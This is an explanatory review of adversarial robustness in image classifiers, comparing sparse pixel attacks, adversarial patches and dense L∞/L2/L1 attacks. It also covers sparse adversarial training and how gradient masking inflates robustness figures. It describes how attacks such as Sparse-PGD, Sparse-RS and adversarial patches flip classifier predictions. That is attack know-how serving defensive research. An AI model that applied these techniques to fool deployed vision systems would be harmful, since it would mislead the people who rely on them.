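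The rest is consistent with the other evidence. The study's networks were trained against attacks between L1 and L2, and the CIFAR-10 results show that training against L1 or L2 attacks makes sparse attacks harder. The study did not test L∞ training, so it doesn't conflict with the low figures for L∞-trained classifiers.

### Training on sparse attacks

sAT and sTRADES show how much protection is possible when the training attack matches the threat. Both train on Sparse-PGD, which splits a change into a colour for every pixel and a mask that selects k of them. At each step, the attack shifts the colours in the direction that raises the classifier's error, according to the sign of the gradient. Gradient steps don't work directly on a mask of zeros and ones, so the attack gives each pixel a score, adjusts the scores with the gradient and selects the k pixels with the highest scores. If the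 selection stays the same for three steps without success, the attack draws new scores at random.

The attack has two versions, the first of which updates only the colours of the selected pixels. The second also updates the colours of unselected pixels, so a pixel may already have a harmful colour when the mask selects it. Sparse-AutoAttack runs both versions and then Sparse-RS, with up to 10,000 steps for each. Each later attack runs only on images that the earlier ones failed to flip.

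Ten thousand steps per image would be far too slow for training, so sAT uses 20. It picks one of the two versions at random for each batch of images and draws new scores after ten unchanged steps. It also trains with a budget of 120 pixels for a test with 20. sTRADES uses the same attack with the TRADES training objective, which lowers the error on the original images and penalises changes in the classifier's output under attack. Details of the attack have a large effect. When sTRADES drew new scores after three unchanged steps instead of ten, its robust accuracy at 20 pixels fell from 61.7% to 51.7%. Training on Sparse-RS does not work well, because 20 steps of random search rarely find a harmful change.

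Sparse training has an even larger effect on larger images. *Sparse-PGD* used ImageNet-100, a selection of 100 ImageNet classes, and a set of German traffic signs enlarged to 224×224 pixels. With 200 changed pixels on ImageNet-100, a normally trained network keeps 0.0% accuracy and sAT keeps 61.2%. With 600 on the traffic signs, the figures are 0.3% and 85.4%. Neither sAT network lost much accuracy on unattacked images, and the ImageNet-100 one was more accurate than the normally trained network, at 86.2% compared with 83.0%. If images of this size were random noise, changing 516 pixels would be enough to flip nearly all of them. The 85.4% at 600 pixels is only an upper limit, but it suggests that traffic signs are far from the case that the concentration theorems cover.

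### How a misleading gradient makes a classifier look safe

Adversarial training can lower the error on attacked images by making changed pixels less harmful. It can also lower the error through gradient masking, in which training alters the gradient so that it leads the attack to harmless pixels, while the harmful ones stay as harmful as before. The error on attacked images falls in both cases, so it doesn't show during training which one has occurred.

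Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, produced an extreme example by cutting sAT's training attack from 20 steps to one. The resulting CIFAR-10 classifier labelled 77.5% of unaltered images correctly and 90.4% of images under the one-step attack, but Sparse-AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 0.0%. Higher accuracy under attack is a clear warning sign. It probably occurs because the attack uses the true label to choose its pixels, so the classifier can learn to infer the label from which pixels were changed.

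Zhong and colleagues also tested whether the one-step attack had chosen the right pixels but changed them too much. Applying only a fifth of each change reduced accuracy to 69.1%, still far from zero, and the changes found by sparse-AutoAttack were mostly at other pixels. They conclude that the one-step attack fails because it picks the wrong pixels. In fast training against L∞ and L2 attacks, the usual fault is instead the size of the change, and the remedies for it do not solve the problem here.

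Their analysis also helps to explain why sparse training is so unstable. A tiny adjustment to the classifier can make a completely different set of pixels the most harmful one to change, so the next training image may differ sharply from the last. The training gradient can then jump, and the upper bound on that jump grows with the distance between the two worst changes. Two changes of 120 pixels each at separate positions can be up to 26.8 apart in L2 distance, compared with at most 3.5 for two dense changes with an L∞ limit of 8/255 and at most 1 for two changes with an L2 limit of 0.5. The TRADES objective smooths the jumps, which fits the finding that sTRADES keeps 31.0% even with one-step training.

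Training with more attack steps does not guarantee robustness to other attacks. *Sparse-PGD* trained two classifiers on PGD₀, a gradient attack that Croce and Hein published in 2019. With 20 changed pixels, the classifiers kept 56.0% and 61.1% accuracy under PGD₀ but only 2.4% and 4.5% under sparse-AutoAttack, no better than classifiers trained against L∞ attacks.

sAT and sTRADES are far sturdier, but most attacks greatly overstate their robustness too:

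| Attack, 20 pixels | sAT | sTRADES |
|---|---|---|
| σ-zero | 78.4% | 85.8% |
| PGD₀ | 75.7% | 85.1% |
| Sparse-PGD, better version | 75.0% | 80.5% |
| GreedyPixel | 73.5% | 83.3% |
| Sparse-RS | 35.2% | 61.4% |
| GRS | 34.8% | 58.0% |
| GRS and sparse-AutoAttack together | 31.9% | 56.3% |

The first four attacks use the gradient to choose their pixels, and all leave sAT with about 75% accuracy, within five percentage points of one another. Sparse-RS, which does not use the gradient, lowers accuracy to less than half of that. A researcher who ran only the first four could easily mistake their similar results for confirmation of the 75% figure.

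*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* measured the gradient directly during its searches. For the five L∞-trained classifiers, the pixels that the gradient ranked higher tended to help the attack more, with rank correlations of 0.22 to 0.28. For sAT and sTRADES, the correlations were −0.24 and −0.17, so following the ranking was worse than choosing pixels at random. The colour the gradient chose was the best one in only 13% and 11% of cases, respectively, which is no better than chance.

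Sparse-PGD moves to each new set of pixels even when the classifier's margin has grown, so a misleading gradient can repeatedly lead it away from a successful attack. Sparse-RS and GRS avoid this because they keep only changes that improve the attack. GRS uses the gradient that these measurements show to be misleading, yet it did better than Sparse-RS on sTRADES by 3.4 percentage points. The paper does not explain why.

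The remaining figures for sparse-trained classifiers are probably still too high. Running the simpler variant of GRS for 23,000 steps instead of 10,000 lowered robust accuracy from 34.2% to 32.1% for sAT and from 58.0% to 55.3% for sTRADES. These drops are small compared with the gap between these classifiers and the L∞-trained ones, whose robust accuracy at the same budget is below 10%.

### Does sparse training protect against dense attacks?

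Protection against sparse attacks does not necessarily carry over to dense ones. In the linear example, spreading the weight evenly instead of concentrating half of it in ten features made the classifier almost a hundred times as resistant to sparse changes, but no more resistant to dense ones.

It is unclear how well sAT and sTRADES resist L∞, L2 and L1 attacks, because GRS tested them only with sparse attacks and *Sparse-PGD* claims only that they resist sparse attacks. Running standard attacks on them with the limits that the other classifiers trained for (8/255, 0.5 and 12, respectively) would settle this. There is some reason to expect low robust accuracy, because the protection fades even when the attacker changes the same number of pixels in a different arrangement. The sAT network for ImageNet-100 keeps 61.2% accuracy when an attack changes 200 scattered pixels, but only 10.0% when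 the 200 pixels form two square patches.

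## Why does protection against dense attacks carry over so weakly?

Training against dense attacks never includes a large change to a single pixel, which seems to explain most of the weak carry-over on photographs. On handwritten digits, the best-known L∞-trained network also learned a filter that blocks small changes and lets large ones through. In theory, protection against one kind of attack can rule out protection against the other, but on CIFAR-10 this conflict has reduced accuracy by only about five percentage points.

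### How little the two sets of changes overlap

If an image has two greyscale pixels, both mid-grey on a scale from 0 to 1, every possible change to it can be plotted as a point, with one axis for each pixel. An L∞ limit of 8/255 allows any change inside a square 0.063 wide, centred on the original image. A sparse attacker who may change only one pixel can reach any point on a cross made of two lines, each of length 1. The square covers only the middle 6.3% of each line. The cross has no area, so the sparse attacker can't reach nearly all of the points in the square.

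If an attack can change two of three pixels, the cross becomes three flat sheets, and the region within the L∞ limit covers 0.4% of each. Each additional feature the attack can change multiplies that share by 0.063. For ten colour pixels, or 30 features, the region covers about one part in 10³⁶. Sparse attacks also tend to use extreme values, and turning a mid-grey value black or white changes it by 0.5, which is 16 times the L∞ limit.

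Raising the L∞ limit to include the large pixel changes that sparse attacks make doesn't work. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point out that an attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniformly grey. Training failed at a smaller limit when Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, retrained that paper's MNIST network with larger limits. The network classified 98.2% of unaltered digits correctly at a limit of 0.3, but only 11.35% at 0.4, the same score as calling every digit a 1.

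Most research on this question measures sparse changes with the L1 distance, which is easier to optimise than L0. The usual CIFAR-10 limit of 12 allows 12 features to move from 0 to 1. In the two-pixel plot, an L1 limit is a diamond. If its tips stick out of the L∞ square and the square's corners stick out of the diamond, the two shapes together form an eight-pointed star. *Provable Robustness Against All Adversarial lp-Perturbations for p ≥ 1* (Croce and Hein, 2019) found that on normally trained networks, none of the changes from its L1 attacks lay inside the L∞ limit, and none from its L∞ attacks lay inside the L1 limit.

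### What L1 and L∞ protection imply for the distances in between

Croce and Hein calculated how much protection against L2 attacks a classifier has if it withstands both L1 and L∞ attacks. Suppose it withstands all changes within an L1 limit of 12 and all changes within an L∞ limit of 8/255. The smallest change in L2 that exceeds both limits moves one feature by 8/255 and each of the other 3,071 by about 1/255. Its L2 length is 0.218, so the classifier withstands every change shorter than that. This guarantee is weak, since the usual L2 limit is 0.5 and the L1 protection alone already guarantees 0.217.

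For a linear classifier the guarantee is much stronger, because a straight boundary can't enter the notches of the star without cutting off one of its points. Let m be the margin, w the largest absolute value of any weight, and W the sum of the weights' absolute values. The classifier withstands the L1 attacks only if 12w ≤ m, and the L∞ attacks only if (8/255)W ≤ m. No weight is larger than w in absolute value, so the sum of the squared weights is at most wW, and therefore at most m²/(12 × 8/255). The L2 distance to the boundary is m divided by the square root of that sum, so it is at least √(12 × 8/255), or about 0.61, which is above the usual limit.

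Two experiments suggest that the linear result is a fair guide to networks, even though networks are not linear. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, attacked a CIFAR-10 network with mixtures of an L1 change and an L∞ change, each scaled down so that the mixture stays within the filled-in star. The network kept 58.0% accuracy under the mixtures, compared with 61.1% when the attacker had to choose one kind of change for each image. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single lp-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, trained a network further on L1 and L∞ attacks alone. It kept 68.1% accuracy under L2 attacks, about the same as networks whose further training included L2 attacks (67.0% to 68.4%).

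None of this covers a large pixel budget. An L1 limit of 12 includes every possible change to four colour pixels, but an attacker with 20 pixels can make changes that total 60.

### Does the overlap predict how much protection carries over?

The small overlap explains why dense training guarantees nothing against sparse attacks, but it doesn't predict how much protection carries over in practice. That depends on more than the size of the changes seen in training. L∞ training helps less against sparse attacks on MNIST digits than on CIFAR-10 photographs, even though the usual L∞ limit is 0.3 on MNIST, or 30% of the way from black to white, and only 8/255, or about 3%, on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, L∞-trained classifiers withstand three to four times as many changed pixels as a normally trained one. On MNIST, the network that Madry and colleagues trained withstands fewer than an undefended one.

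### A filter that stops small changes and passes large ones

The MNIST network correctly classifies 98.8% of unaltered digits and 89.3% under the strongest L∞ attack that Madry and colleagues tried. Its first layer has 32 filters, and training reduced the weights in all but three to nearly zero. Each of the three has a single large weight, so it processes one pixel at a time, subtracting a threshold and outputting zero if the result is negative.

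Tramèr and Boneh give approximate formulas for the three filters in one version of the network. For a pixel with value x, the formulas are 0.6(x − 0.3), 1.34(x − 0.3) and 0.86(x − 0.7), with negative results replaced by zero.

| Pixel value | First filter | Second filter | Third filter | First minus 0.7 × third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (black) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0 | 0.24 |
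| 1 (white) | 0.42 | 0.94 | 0.26 | 0.24 |

Nearly all MNIST pixels are black or white. A dense attacker can raise a black pixel to 0.3 at most, which leaves all three outputs at zero. Lowering a white pixel to 0.7 does change the outputs, but the next layer can cancel this change by subtracting 0.7 times the third filter from the first, as in the last column. The result is 0 for any pixel below 0.3 and 0.24 for any pixel above 0.7, so changing a black or white pixel by up to 0.3 does not affect it.

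When a sparse attacker turns a black pixel white, the outputs jump from zero to exactly the values that a real white pixel produces, so the rest of the network can't distinguish the two. In the last column, the attacker doesn't have to make the pixel fully white, because 0.7 has the same effect as 1.

### The attacks that broke the MNIST network

Sharma and Chen were among the first to show that this protection carries over weakly. They created adversarial digits on three undefended networks, without access to the defended one, using an attack that penalises the L1 size of the change. At a moderate setting, 94.5% of these digits also fooled the defended network. Their changes had an average L1 size of 34 and an average largest change of 0.97, far above the limit of 0.3 that the network was trained to withstand. A dense attack transferred in the same way fooled the network 99.9% of the time,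 but its changes had an average L1 size of 271 and left clearly visible noise.

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, attacked the network directly and counted the changed pixels. Their gradient-free Pointwise attack adds random black and white pixels until the label flips, then restores them one at a time as long as the label stays wrong. For comparison, they also attacked an undefended network and the Binary CNN, which rounds every pixel to black or white before classifying.

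| | Undefended | Binary CNN | L∞-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median L∞ distance to a flip | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Accuracy at L∞ 0.3 | 0% | 64% | 88% |
| Median L2 distance | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Median pixels changed | 9 | 11 | 4 |
| Accuracy with 12 pixels changed | 19% | 38% | 0% |

Changing four pixels was enough to fool the L∞-trained network, fewer than half as many as it took to fool the undefended one. Turning random pixels black or white, with no attempt to restore any of them, changed the L∞-trained network's prediction after a median of 13.5 pixels, compared with 44 for the undefended network.

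The Binary CNN helps test the filter explanation because its rounding blocks small changes much as the learned thresholds do. It raised the median L∞ distance just as far, yet an attacker had to change 11 pixels to fool it, slightly more than for the undefended network. Thresholds therefore explain why the L∞ protection fails to carry over, but not why adversarial training lowered the pixel count from nine to four. Madry and colleagues found that the second layer of their network also had fairly sparse weights, with a much wider range of values than in a normally trained network. In a linear classifier, concentrated weights reduce the number of features an attacker has to change. Something similar may have happened here, though nobody seems to have tested it.

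Counting threshold filters is a poor way to judge a network. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2019) found no consistent relation between the number of these filters and either accuracy under attack or gradient masking. Madry and colleagues also built the modifications they had found into a network by hand, without adversarial training, and a simple dense attack fooled it on every test image.

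### Why gradient attacks missed the weakness

Madry and colleagues tested their network with L2 attacks and believed it resisted them well. The median L2 distance in their results was above 5, but Schott and colleagues reduced it to 1.4 with an attack that doesn't use gradients.

Tramèr and Boneh traced the error to the threshold filters. When a pixel is black, all three filters output zero, and they still do if the pixel brightens slightly. The gradient at that pixel is therefore almost zero, so it doesn't indicate that a larger change would switch the filters on. This doesn't hinder dense attacks, because no change within their limit switches these filters on. In Tramèr and Boneh's own L∞-trained MNIST network, accuracy was 66.9% under a gradient attack with an L1 limit of 10 and 15.0% under the Pointwise attack with the same limit.

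The same comparison shows that this explanation doesn't extend to photographs. On their L∞-trained CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 19.4% under the gradient attack and 52.7% under the Pointwise attack, so the gradient helped find the weak pixels. A threshold can remove small changes from images of digits because almost no pixels lie between black and white. Pixels in photographs take values across the whole range, so a filter that removed all the small differences would also erase much of the picture.

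### One strong feature against many weak ones

The two kinds of protection might also conflict, so that no classifier can have both. Tramèr and Boneh prove this for a simple kind of data. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y with some fixed probability and −y otherwise. The other d features are weak, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean yη and standard deviation 1, where η is proportional to 1/√d.

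Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η is 0.02. Each weak feature is almost useless for predicting the label on its own, but their sum averages 200 for one label and −200 for the other, with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign is correct 97.7% of the time. A dense attacker who may change each feature by 0.04 can shift the sum by 400, enough to move its average from 200 to −200, while barely changing the strong feature. An attacker with an L1 limit of 2 can shift the sum by at most 2, but can flip the strong feature from +1 to −1.

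A classifier that uses only the strong feature resists the dense attack, and one that uses only the weak features resists the sparse attack. According to the theorem, no classifier has a lower average error across the two attacks than guessing would, when the dense attack has an L∞ limit of 2η and the sparse attack has an L1 limit of 2.

To prove it, Tramèr and Boneh take an input labelled +1 and let the dense attacker reverse its weak features, so that the strong feature still follows the pattern for +1 but the weak features follow the pattern for −1. Then they take an input labelled −1 and let the other attacker flip its strong feature, which produces the same combination. The two altered inputs come from the same distribution, so the classifier predicts +1 equally often for both. Its accuracy on the first kind therefore equals its error rate on the second. The same holds with the labels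 swapped, so the average of the accuracies under the two attacks cannot exceed 50%.

The second attack changes only one feature, so the proof applies unchanged to an L0 budget of one. But the proof depends on the strong signal being in a single feature. If the data had 41 copies of that feature, a classifier could take a majority vote among them. An attacker who flipped 20 copies would leave 21 intact, and a dense change of 0.04 wouldn't flip any. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph carry much of the same information, so images may be closer to the case with many copies. Tramèr and Boneh caution that their data are much simpler than real data and don't necessarily show that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice.

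### What the conflict costs on images

Tramèr and Boneh trained some networks against one kind of attack and others against whichever of several attacks was most effective on each training image. On MNIST, they limited perturbations to 0.3 in L∞, 10 in L1 and 2 in L2. On CIFAR-10, they used only L∞ and L1 attacks, with limits of 4/255 and about 7.8. Union accuracy is the share of images that a network classifies correctly under all of these attacks.

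| Dataset | Trained against | L∞ | L1 | L2 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | L∞ | 91.1% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 6.8% |
| MNIST | L1 | 0.0% | 78.5% | 50.6% | 0.0% |
| MNIST | L2 | 0.4% | 68.0% | 71.8% | 0.4% |
| MNIST | All three | 71.7% | 62.6% | 56.0% | 52.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞ | 71.0% | 16.4% | – | 16.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | L1 | 53.4% | 66.2% | – | 53.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Both | 65.7% | 62.5% | – | 61.1% |

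If defending against one attack didn't conflict with defending against another, one network could match each specialist on its own attack. Its union accuracy could then be as high as the weakest specialist's score, which is 71.8% on MNIST. The network trained on all three attacks falls 19 points short of that. Much of this gap comes from masked gradients. The network learned threshold filters that kept the L1 and L2 attacks used in training from finding its weaknesses, so training did little to correct them.

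On CIFAR-10 the ceiling is 66.2% and the shortfall is five points. The networks trained on both attacks reached 100% accuracy in training, so the difficulty is in extending the protection to new images. Tramèr and Boneh suspect that the networks memorise the training images because they don't learn features that resist both attacks. They also found that most images withstand either both attacks or neither, which suggests that some images are easier to classify robustly.

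The table shows an asymmetry that neither the overlap nor the theorem predicts. On CIFAR-10, a network trained against L1 attacks had 53.4% accuracy under L∞ attacks, while one trained against L∞ attacks had only 16.4% under L1 attacks. The L∞ limit was half the usual size, which probably raised the first figure. Croce and Hein report that neither kind of training gives much protection against the other kind of attack.

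A classifier from Schott and colleagues shows that protection against both sparse and dense attacks is possible on digits too. It learns a separate model of what each digit looks like and picks the digit whose model best explains the image. To fool the version that also rounds pixels to black or white, sparse attacks had to change a median of 36 pixels, and dense attacks needed an L∞ distance of 0.44. Both figures are well above those for the L∞-trained network, though a stronger sparse attack later needed fewer pixels. The method also didn't extend readily to photographs. In a preliminary test, it correctly classified only 54% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images.

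### Training against several distances at once

If L∞-trained classifiers are vulnerable to sparse attacks mainly because they haven't seen large changes in training, a little exposure to such changes should help a lot. Croce and Hein tested this on CIFAR-10 in 2021 by training an L∞-trained ResNet-18 for three more epochs, switching between L1 and L∞ attacks.

| | L∞ (8/255) | L2 (0.5) | L1 (12) | Union | No attack |
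|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 48.1% | 59.8% | 7.7% | 7.7% | 83.7% |
| After | 44.3% | 68.1% | 48.7% | 42.2% | 82.7% |

The network gained 41 points under L1 attacks and lost four under L∞ attacks. This is hard to reconcile with a strong conflict between the two kinds of robustness, and is the best evidence that, on photographs, protection carries over weakly mainly because networks haven't been exposed to sparse attacks in training. The same procedure raised the union accuracy of a much larger network to more than 51%.

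Work from 2026 has raised union accuracy by a few percentage points. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) combines several expert networks and chooses among them for each image. Its union accuracy is 18.2% on CIFAR-100, compared with 15.2% and 15.9% for two other methods, and 39.7% on ImageNet-100, compared with 35.8% and 37.5%. *S2O* (2026) adds a penalty based on the statistics of the network's weights to an existing method, and reports the highest union accuracy so far for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

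These gains don't show that the conflict has lessened. *Robust CurveMoE* also improved accuracy under each attack separately, so the specialists' scores might rise just as much with the same design. On CIFAR-10, the shortfall was five points in Tramèr and Boneh's experiment. After Croce and Hein's further training, union accuracy was six points below the original network's L∞ score, though the limits differ too much for a close comparison. These union accuracies also all use L1 as the sparse test, rather than a limit on the number of pixels changed.

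Conflicts also appear when training covers a wider range of attacks. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) started from an L∞-trained CIFAR-10 network and measured how training on each of 21 attacks affected resistance to the others. Overall, the losses slightly outweighed the gains. Training on attacks that limit the distance from the original image helped against most semantic attacks, which alter broader properties of the picture, but training on most semantic attacks tended to weaken protection against the distance-limited ones.

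Most published robust classifiers have not had this mixed training. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten RobustBench classifiers against attacks measured by several distances. Their worst accuracy across these distances averaged 23.5 points below their L∞ accuracy, and those trained against L∞ attacks were consistently weakest against L1 attacks.

### Does concentration itself do the damage?

L1 attacks usually put much of their change into a few features. If large changes are especially harmful, forcing the attack to spread out should weaken it. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) tested this by capping how far any single feature could move, while keeping the L1 limit at 4 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and at 20 for ImageNet. The cap started at the full range, then fell in steps from 64/255 to 2/255. The cap applied throughout the attack's search,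 so the attack could move the lost change to other features.

Three L1 attacks were tested on six normally trained networks, with a cap on how much each feature could change. In all 18 combinations, the attack kept at least 95% of its original successes under some cap of 32/255 or lower. At the tightest such cap, the median attack kept 97% of its successes, its largest change to any feature fell by 80%, and the effective number of features sharing the change almost tripled. For one attack on an ImageNet ResNet-50, a cap of 4/255 lowered the success rate only from 89% to 85%.

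Shirian and colleagues reran the uncapped attacks with the same L1 size for each image, and the uncapped changes were still more concentrated, so the capped attacks didn't succeed simply by using a smaller total. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, one attack effectively used 37 features without the cap and 90 with it. Trimming finished attacks to fit the cap was far less effective than applying the cap during the search. With a cap of 16/255, trimming left one attack with 47% success and another with 4%, while both reached 92% when the cap was applied during the search.

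For normally trained classifiers, then, attacks do not need to concentrate their changes at these limits, but this result has two weaknesses. First, the limits are generous. Attacks that succeed on about 90% of images are probably allowed more change than they need on many of them, so spreading the change may make the attacks less efficient without causing many failures. When the L1 limit was halved, ten of the 18 combinations needed a looser cap and none could use a tighter one, which fits this explanation. Second, the uncapped attacks sometimes searched poorly, which made it easier for capped attacks to keep 95% of their success rate. On an ImageNet transformer, one attack succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap and on 78.8% with a cap of 32/255, even though every change allowed under the cap was also allowed without it.

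L∞-trained classifiers should react differently to a cap on how much each pixel value can change, because a cap of 8/255 confines the attack to the changes they trained on. Shirian and colleagues tested two L∞-trained XCiT transformers, one for CIFAR-10 and one for ImageNet. APGD-L1, a standard gradient attack, lost more than 5% of its successes on both at every cap of 64/255 or lower. It stayed within that 5% loss at a cap of 32/255 on a CIFAR-10 network trained only against L1 attacks, but needed a cap of 64/255 on one trained against L1, L2 and L∞ together. Concentrating the changes in a few pixels therefore seems to matter most when training has already made the classifier resistant to small changes. The second attack, SLIDE, fits this pattern less well. It kept 97% of its successes on the CIFAR-10 transformer with a cap of 64/255 and lost none on the ImageNet one with a cap of 4/255.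 But SLIDE handles its limits differently when it runs without a cap, so its capped and uncapped results are not strictly comparable.

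## Are scattered pixels or a contiguous patch the greater threat?

Scattered pixels are the greater threat when the attacker can edit the image file. For any number of pixels, the best scattered attack is at least as strong as the best patch. Against normally trained classifiers, a patch needs about 2.5 to 5 times as many pixels to have the same effect. An attacker who can only place an object in front of a camera is better off with a patch. Patches also outperform scattered pixels in some experiments because a good patch is easier to find than a good set of scattered pixels.

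### Every patch is also a scattered attack

An adversarial patch is a contiguous region of an image that the attacker may fill with any colours. It is usually a square, and the attacker usually chooses its position. A scattered attack with a budget of 25 pixels may change any 25 pixels, including the 25 that make up a 5×5 square. So if a 5×5 patch flips a prediction, a successful 25-pixel scattered attack exists. The reverse doesn't hold, because most sets of 25 pixels don't form a square.

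A 224×224 image has 220 × 220 = 48,400 positions for a 5×5 patch, but about 10⁹² sets of 25 pixels. A program can try a good part of the patch positions. For each image, *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components* (Croce and Hein, 2022) optimised the colours of a 16×16 patch at 365 positions, then put most of the effort into the best fifth. No program can try a comparable share of the 10⁹² pixel sets, so a scattered attack has to rely on a search that may miss the best ones.

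This relation provides a check on published figures. A classifier's true robust accuracy against 25 scattered pixels can be no higher than its robust accuracy under 5×5 patches. If the measured figure for scattered pixels is higher, the search for scattered-pixel attacks missed some that would have succeeded.

### Why attackers still use patches

An attacker can print a patch and stick it on an object. Scattered pixels are much harder to reproduce physically, because each printed dot would have to line up with a single pixel in the camera's image, and a small movement of the camera would shift them all. Resizing also weakens scattered pixels. If software halves an image's width and height by averaging 2×2 blocks, a lone white pixel on a black background drops to a quarter of its brightness. A 20×20 patch shrinks to 10×10, but its larger areas of colour survive.

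Tom Brown and colleagues made the idea well known with *Adversarial Patch* (2017). They optimised one patch over many photographs, positions, sizes and rotations so that it would work in new scenes. When they put a printed copy next to a banana, a classifier labelled the scene "toaster". In *LaVAN* (2018), Danny Karmon, Daniel Zoran and Yoav Goldberg showed that a patch covering about 2% of an image could usually fool an ImageNet classifier, even without covering the main object.

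A universal patch works on many images. Croce and colleagues made universal 50×50-pixel patches, which cover 5% of the image, for ten target classes and placed them at random positions on 500 new photographs. Their best method that used only the classifier's scores produced the chosen label 72.9% of the time on a VGG network. A method with access to the gradient did so 99.6% of the time.

These patches worked on new images but rarely on new networks. Gradient-based patches made for a ResNet-50 produced the chosen label on the VGG 3.3% of the time, and patches made for the VGG never did so on the ResNet-50. Universal patches also need to be fairly large. According to *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (2021), they succeed on very few images when they cover only 0.5% of the picture.

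### How many more pixels does a patch need?

Croce and colleagues used the same kind of random search, with 10,000 tries per image, to attack with scattered pixels, patches and frames (borders along the edge of the image). The table shows how often each attack changed the prediction of two normally trained ImageNet networks.

| Shape | Pixels | Share of the image | Success, VGG | Success, ResNet-50 |
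|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | 50 | 0.1% | 97.6% | 94.6% |
| 20×20 patch | 400 | 0.8% | 87.8% | 79.5% |
| Frame, 2 pixels wide | 1,776 | 3.5% | 90.2% | 94.0% |

The scattered attack did best on both networks with an eighth of the patch's pixels. Its lead was larger when the attack had to produce a particular label. With 150 scattered pixels, it succeeded on about 90% of images for the VGG and 80% for the ResNet after 20,000 tries. A 40×40 patch (1,600 pixels) reached only 72.7% and 55.6% after 50,000 tries.

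Random search understates what patches can do, though. A gradient attack with the same 20×20 patches succeeded on 98.3% of images for the VGG and 82.2% for the ResNet. A gradient attack on the frames never failed, even though frames can't move and rarely cover the main object.

Comparing the strongest attack for each shape is more informative. Croce and Hein's 16×16 patches (256 pixels) left a normally trained ResNet-50 with 1.2% robust accuracy. Against a network of the same type, the strongest scattered attacks leave 2.0% at 50 pixels and 0.3% at 100. On CIFAR-10, *Sparse-PGD* reports 1.7% under a single 5×5 patch, while scattered attacks leave 5.0% at five pixels and 0.5% at eight. In both cases, a patch needs about 2.5 to 5 times as many pixels to do similar damage. The comparison is approximate because the tests used different images, and a better search could lower any of these accuracies.

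*Seeing Isn't Believing* (2025) uses a generator network to produce adversarial patches. On an ImageNet ResNet, 8×8 patches succeeded on 19.3% of images, 32×32 patches on 97.8%, and patches of 64×64 or larger on nearly all. The 32×32 patches also produced the attacker's chosen label on 93.8% of images. However, each covers 1,024 pixels, about 20 times as many as the scattered attacks need to change most predictions.

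Small patches depend heavily on where they go. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025) tested 10×10 patches on a ResNet-18. They fooled it on 27% of correctly classified images when a segmentation model guided the placement, 18% at random positions and 14% at fixed ones. (The paper gives the patch's share of the image as 2%, but 100 of 50,176 pixels is 0.2%.)

Patches can also be large and hard to notice. *IAP* (2025) reports 99.2% success with a circular patch that covers 11% of the image. This attack belongs to a different threat model from one limited to 50 pixels, even though both count as sparse.

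### Sixteen pixels in six arrangements

In *Sparse vs Contiguous Adversarial Pixel Perturbations in Multimodal Models*, Botocan, Meier and Dolamic (2024) compared attacks that changed the same number of pixels (4, 9 or 16) in different arrangements. The pixels were either scattered freely or arranged in a row, a column, one of two diagonals or a square patch. For each of six models, they chose 100 ImageNet photographs that the model classified correctly.

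Four of the models (ALIGN, AltCLIP, CLIP and GroupViT) learned from pairs of images and captions. They classify a photograph by finding the best-fitting caption, such as "a photo of" followed by a class name. The other two, ResNet-50 and VAN, are ordinary ImageNet classifiers. ALIGN, ResNet-50 and VAN process images with convolutions, and the other three use transformers.

The attacker saw only the model's output probabilities and searched by differential evolution. This method keeps a population of candidate changes, here 300, and creates new ones by combining existing ones. The best 300 survive each round, and the attack uses 30,000 tries over 100 rounds. For comparison, Botocan and colleagues drew the same number of candidates at random.

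Scattered pixels were the most effective attack at every pixel budget on CLIP, GroupViT, ResNet-50 and VAN. Changing 4 scattered pixels made CLIP output the attacker's chosen label for 50% of images, and changing 16 did so for 68%. Patches of the same sizes succeeded on 33% and 50%. Patches usually came second, ahead of rows, columns and diagonals. On AltCLIP, scattered pixels did better than patches at 4 and 9 pixels, but patches did slightly better at 16.

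ALIGN was the exception. Patches and scattered pixels were almost equally effective against it at 4 pixels, but patches were clearly more effective at 9 and 16. When any wrong label counted as a success, a 4×4 patch fooled ALIGN on 99 of the 100 images by changing less than 0.02% of each image's pixels.

A 4×4 patch is itself a set of 16 pixels, so the scattered attack could have used every one of those patches. The best possible scattered attack with 16 pixels therefore also fools ALIGN on at least 99 of these images, and the measured attack did worse only because its search missed solutions that were available to it. The scattered search was also harder, because it had to choose 80 numbers (two coordinates and three colour values for each pixel), while the patch search had to choose 50. ALIGN's input has 81,796 possible positions for a 4×4 patch and about 10⁶⁵ possible sets of 16 pixels.

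Randomly drawn patches, with no evolution, fooled ALIGN on 85% of images, almost as many as the evolved scattered attack. Harmful patches must be common enough for 30,000 random draws to include one for most images. When the attack had to produce a chosen label, random draws of the other arrangements succeeded on less than 40% of images. An attacker with few tries would therefore do better with a patch on ALIGN, even though the scattered threat model also allows every patch.

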